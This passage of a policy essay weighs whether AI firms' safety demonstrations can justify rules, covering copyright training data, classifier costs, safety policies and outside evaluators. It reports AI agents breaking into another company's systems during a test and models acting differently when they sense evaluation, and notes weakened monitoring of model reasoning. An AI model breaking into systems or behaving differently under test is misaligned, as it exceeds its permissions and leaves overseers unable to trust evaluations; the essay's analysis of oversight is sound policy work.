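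None of this shows that a model trained with permission can match the leading ones. The Comma models are small, and no one is publicly known to have spent a frontier developer's budget on training a model with openly licensed text alone. The supply of such text may also be too small. *The German Commons* (2025) gathered 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, less than a sixth of what the smaller Comma training run used. Its introduction also calls it infeasible to get consent from authors across the whole web, which supports part of OpenAI's argument. A company could still buy licenses from large publishers, but its ability to do so would depend more on its finances than on its technology.

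Some newer models are open in a different sense. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a model released this October, states that all the training data is public and identifies every dataset. However, being able to read a newspaper's website doesn't give anyone permission to reproduce it. The list makes it much easier to check which material a developer used, but a regulator should not treat it as proof that the owners agreed.

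OpenAI's wording also makes the claim hard to test over time. "Today's leading AI models" meant those of 2023. If a model trained on licensed text eventually matches them, OpenAI could make the same claim about whichever models lead by then. A committee that receives such a claim should ask which tests, and what score, would disprove it.

British legislators heard both sides of the argument. Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse* quoted OpenAI's statement in 2024 in reporting the committee's complaint that ministers had done too little. In a later inquiry into AI and copyright, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned technology industry representatives and also heard from Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, which campaigns for creators' rights.

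In March 2026 the committee concluded that British copyright law was not out of date, and blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The government had favored letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but creative industries overwhelmingly rejected that plan, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In its *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, the UK government now promises not to reform the law until ministers are confident that the changes will meet their objectives. The small open models may have made OpenAI's claim less persuasive, but the objections of writers, musicians and publishers probably did more to stop the plan.

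### The five disputes compared

"Not established" in the last column means that there is no clear evidence either way.

| Dispute | Claim, and its kind | What someone showed | Measured cost | Who checked it | Did lawmakers or regulators use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for weapons information | No clear company claim that it is impossible; Anthropic's doubts about its own first system concerned cost and a spoiled product | Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026 | Overhead of 23.7%, then about 1%; 0.38 points more refusals, then 0.05% of traffic refused | Anthropic, with paid outside attackers; government institutes attacked some versions | Not established |
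| Safeguards in open models | AI Alliance, Meta and others, 2024: "not at all" and "not by every firm" | Filtered models that resisted long fine-tuning, 2025 | 0.83% of training computing; no general loss seen | The researchers, including a government institute; models and code are public | Not established; too late for SB 1047 |
| Text watermarks | No clear claim; OpenAI held its tool back, partly for fear of a spoiled product | Google's SynthID-Text in Gemini, 2024 | No drop in user ratings; computing cost "not high," by Google's account | Google, in a journal article; the method is public | Not in the European and Californian acts of 2024, which came first |
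| Location of AI chips | Trade associations: "not by the deadline" and "not at full scale"; Nvidia accepted that software checks were feasible | Google's reported tracking of its own chips; Nvidia's optional software, 2025 | None published | No public independent test | Foster posted the report about Google while promoting his bill |
| Training without unlicensed text | OpenAI, December 2023: "not at all" and "not without spoiling the product" | Comma models on openly licensed text, 2025 | Behind the best web text in a test of small models; cost of licenses unknown | Separate researchers compared the training text | Not established; a Lords committee took evidence on licensing |

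## Whether one AI developer's demonstration could lead to a rule for all

Anthropic's safety classifiers are the closest equivalent in AI to Honda's engine. But a regulator who wanted every frontier developer to screen for weapons information would still have to put Anthropic's evidence through the same steps used for cars and heaters.

### Safety classifiers, from motive to rule

In the heater market, Alder gains by speaking only if the rule costs its rivals more than it costs Alder. Classifiers don't fit that pattern well, because if every large developer can screen its traffic for about 1 percent more computing, a rule gives Anthropic almost no advantage over OpenAI or Google. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers another motive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned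 down, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to think so, but a good reputation with recruits and customers would explain why a firm published a method it could have kept to itself.

Developers of open-weight models are the exception because their users can remove a classifier, so a rule that required one could shut these developers out of the market. Anthropic's evidence deserves more suspicion if someone uses it to support a rule that covers these developers.

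An outside tester would have to repeat Anthropic's measurements on the service that customers use. The tester would write secret questions, pay people to attack the system, and record how much computing the model needs with screening on and off. Rare failures take many attempts to measure. Anthropic's one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 24 per million, at 95 percent confidence and assuming failures are independent. To show the rate is below 10 per million, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

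A hypothetical developer, Cedar, illustrates the published costs in dollars. Cedar spends $2 billion a year on computing to answer 10 billion customer requests. Suppose one refusal in a hundred drives away a customer who pays $240 a year.

| | Anthropic's 2025 system | Anthropic's 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Yearly cost of the computing | $474 million | $20 million |
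| Requests refused | 38 million | 5 million |
| Yearly revenue lost with customers who leave | $91 million | $12 million |
| Total | $565 million | $32 million |

Cedar could reasonably call the rule expensive with the older system, which costs almost 6 cents a request, but the newer one costs about a third of a cent. If better chips and software halve the cost of running a given model every year, Cedar would make up the older system's overhead in about 112 days and the newer one's in about five.

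Cedar's objections about cost and deadlines are therefore weak, but it could still object that the classifier makes its product worse. An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. If questions about biology and chemistry make up 1 percent of Cedar's traffic and account for all the refusals, the newer system refuses 5 percent of those questions. A university laboratory might find that intolerable, even though most customers would never notice the classifier.

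Smaller firms have a better case than Cedar. Suppose that building, attacking and updating the classifier costs $15 million a year for a firm of any size. That adds less than 1 percent to Cedar's computing bill, but 75 percent to the bill of a start-up that spends $20 million on computing. If the start-up's model also needs only a fifth as much computing per request as Cedar's, running the same classifier adds 5 percent to the computing for each request instead of 1 percent.

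The regulator could test whether others can copy the method by having an independent team install it on another company's model, using only what Anthropic has published. If the team failed, the likely reason would be that the published material left out necessary details, and the regulator could ask Anthropic to share them with other developers in confidence.

A rule based on this evidence would cover only models that a company runs for its customers. It might allow up to 25 serious failures per million attempts on an official test, and the classifier could refuse at most 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic. Developers would repeat the test for each new model and pay a daily fee for running one that had failed. Small firms could have more time to comply, or buy screening from a supplier. The rule could not require developers to stop every attack, because nobody has shown that this is possible.

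### What the car regulators had

The EPA had a numerical limit, an official test, a deadline and a penalty. The main laws on frontier AI, which are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, have some of these.

| | American cars for 1975 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 of carbon monoxide per mile | None on danger | None on danger | None on danger |
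| Official test | EPA certification | No standard one; developers evaluate their own models, and the European Commission can run evaluations too | None; developers describe their own | None; developers describe their own |
| Deadline | 1975 model year | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Penalty | No sale without a certificate; up to $10,000 a car | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can order a model off the market | Up to $1 million a violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

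The large numbers in these laws only determine who has to comply. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer above the threshold has to assess the dangers, write down how it will manage them and report serious incidents, but it largely chooses for itself how much risk is acceptable.

A 2025 Illinois law sets a clearer prohibition in a narrower field. It forbids companies from using AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. An inspector can tell whether a company offers therapy much more easily than whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

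Governments can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control." The best known was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A lawsuit can punish a company for such an incident, but it does not set a standard that other companies' models must meet before release.

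One developer's demonstration can disprove a rival's claim that a rule is infeasible only if the rule sets a specific limit. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include one such limit. He wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to help build the next one, and an inspector could check the dates. But Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. A rival could accept the results of that trial and still object that a 60-day wait would ruin it.

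### What a low price leaves unproved

Anyone with the right instrument can measure the carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust, but there is no similar way to count the attacks a classifier has prevented, because most people who ask about dangerous chemicals would never have made a weapon, and those who would have don't say so.

A cheaper system doesn't have to reduce risk as much to be worthwhile. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. Cedar's $20 million of extra computing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 5,000 a year. At $474 million, the classifier would have to lower it by about 1 in 211. But no record of past attacks could confirm either reduction. If the true reduction is one in a million, the benefit is $100,000 a year, far less than even the cheaper system costs. Anthropic's evidence establishes the cost but provides little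 information about the benefit, which regulators have to judge from expert opinion about who might attack and how much a model would help them.

A second difficulty is that models can behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affected its behavior. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize a test, but a model may learn to recognize one without anyone intending it. This matters more for a rule about what AI agents do when they work alone than for one about weapons classifiers, which are meant to stop human attackers. A company could show that its agents never broke into another firm's computers in 10,000 trials, but this would be weak evidence of how they behave in real use if they had detected that they were being tested.

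Safeguards can also stop working as models improve. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. This takes little extra work because the text already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it was less able to monitor the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. If a regulator had required such monitoring because it worked on earlier models, developers could still have complied, but the rule would have become less effective.

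The classifier's probe has the same weakness in principle, since a new model's internal values may be harder to interpret. The EPA had to predict how a car's catalyst would wear over 50,000 miles, while an AI regulator has to predict how a safeguard will perform on a model that doesn't exist yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities that help speed up AI research are getting harder to measure, so it may be unclear when a model has become strong enough to need a new test. A demonstration should therefore count only for the model on which it was made.

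### How company safety policies became law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy requires stronger safeguards as models reach set levels of capability, and the original version committed the company to pausing training if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. They also said they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025. SB 53 then required large developers in California to write such a policy, publish it and follow it.

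This is the best example of one AI developer's practice becoming a rule for others. It took about two years, far less time than the campaign for safer table saws. But before an earlier summit, held in November 2023, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, so OpenAI and Google were under pressure from a government as well as from Anthropic.

The practice of writing a policy spread most easily, but any company can write one, and doing so proves only that writing one is feasible. The promise to pause if safeguards were lacking was harder to make. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the position in which the judges of 1973 imagined Ford, where the firm that keeps to the stricter standard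 loses customers to those that don't.

California's SB 53 would not have stopped the change, because a developer may revise its policy as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Companies can also keep the document they write for the law separate from the policy they actually follow. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He worries that a less careful company could easily satisfy a law that requires only a report on risks.

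Even a sincere company has to decide whether it has reached its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. There was no similar dispute about whether Honda's cars emitted less than 3.4 grams.

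### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The second case dates from 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he called on governments to require other frontier companies to give the same access.

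Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, the head of rival developer OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. He did so before Anthropic had shown that the practice worked. Anthropic's example was one of several reasons for OpenAI to act, including pressure over the Hugging Face break-in. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

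Anthropic's first named evaluator was a poor test of independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and would also be paid by it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

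The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

OpenAI announced its own program a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave and work internally. The table compares the terms of the two programs.

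| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with continuing access | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; others by project |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | What OpenAI agrees each project needs, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records |
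| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged material, the design of the models | The company's internal Slack messages, among other things |
| What they can publish | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions that METR may question in public | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

The OpenAI projects could still reveal important problems. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether the company's tests catch deception and manipulation.

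But this is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

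OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise." The published terms support his criticism, though he may have a grievance over his dismissal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI's announcement refers to the White House Accord but leaves out Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz still welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

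Anthropic's openness has limits too. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews. Since October 2025, the company's scores on a combined index of capability tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the new program of embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how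 well that program works.

Anthropic's program is good evidence that a frontier developer can give six outsiders broad access and keep operating, but weaker evidence that the public will learn what they find. A law that required only "employee-like access" would let each company decide what the phrase means, and OpenAI's version shows how much the meaning can narrow in two months. Legislators could instead copy the most generous terms either company has accepted, such as METR's right to publish without a veto, and add a right to speak privately with any employee.

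### A race to the top or regulatory capture

Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, meaning "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market pressure to spread them. He can point to real examples, none of which required a regulator to know in advance what was possible. Safety policies spread from one company to many and then into law. OpenAI now has outsiders examining its training, which it might not have allowed if Anthropic hadn't offered the same. Publishing the classifier method lets competitors skip years of work.

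His critics think the strategy serves Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

This charge is plausible because a company can gain by raising its rivals' costs. A rule requiring classifiers would hurt the start-up with the $20 million computing bill far more than it would hurt Cedar, and open-weight developers might have no way to comply. A company in the lead may also gain from a limit on speed, because it becomes harder to overtake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's evaluators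 may reassure investors as well as legislators.

But some of what Anthropic asks for is hard to explain this way. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to adopt stricter rules, and he says companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. A firm that wanted a comfortable federal rule would normally ask for protection from both stricter state rules and liability. A wait before using new models for research would also do the most harm to a company whose models speed up its research the most, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is such a company. Anthropic has already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, although outsiders can't tell how much the delay hurt it.

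The charge is strongest against rules that have high fixed costs or don't exempt firms that can't comply, and a regulator can address much of it by changing those features. The charge also doesn't make Anthropic's measurements wrong. DuPont, for example, expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and its substitutes still worked. Karpf's conclusion is also quite different from Sacks's, because he doubts that AI companies should police themselves. That doubt is a reason for public regulation and public tests.

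### Objections that have nothing to do with feasibility

Much of the resistance to AI rules would remain even if every safeguard were free. Trump has argued for lighter regulation because China might catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins," and reports that China dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook." Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei's call.

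A demonstration can answer part of this. If someone says that screening for weapons information would give China the lead, a good reply is that Cedar needs five days to recover the cost. This doesn't answer an objection to a 60-day wait, because that rule is meant to slow companies down, and its burden can be reduced only by shortening the wait.

Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. No company could disprove this by pausing, since the claim is about what other countries would do. The relevant evidence would be the size of the American lead and whether governments could verify an agreement. He would protect the lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. That might persuade some opponents to accept a slower pace, but it would also give Chinese officials more reason to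 see the plan as an attempt to hold them back.

Other opponents want a different rule. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Evidence that Anthropic can manage today's models at low cost would not change their minds, because they object to future models.

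Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Whether a rule passes may depend more on votes in Congress than on the evidence. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. They may still face opposition from the White House.

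If Congress considers a waiting period, the 14-day trial will be the most useful thing Anthropic can offer. Legislators would want to know how much research the company lost, whether its staff found any dangerous behavior in those two weeks, and whether METR could confirm that nobody used the new model early. They should also ask Anthropic to try a 60-day wait.
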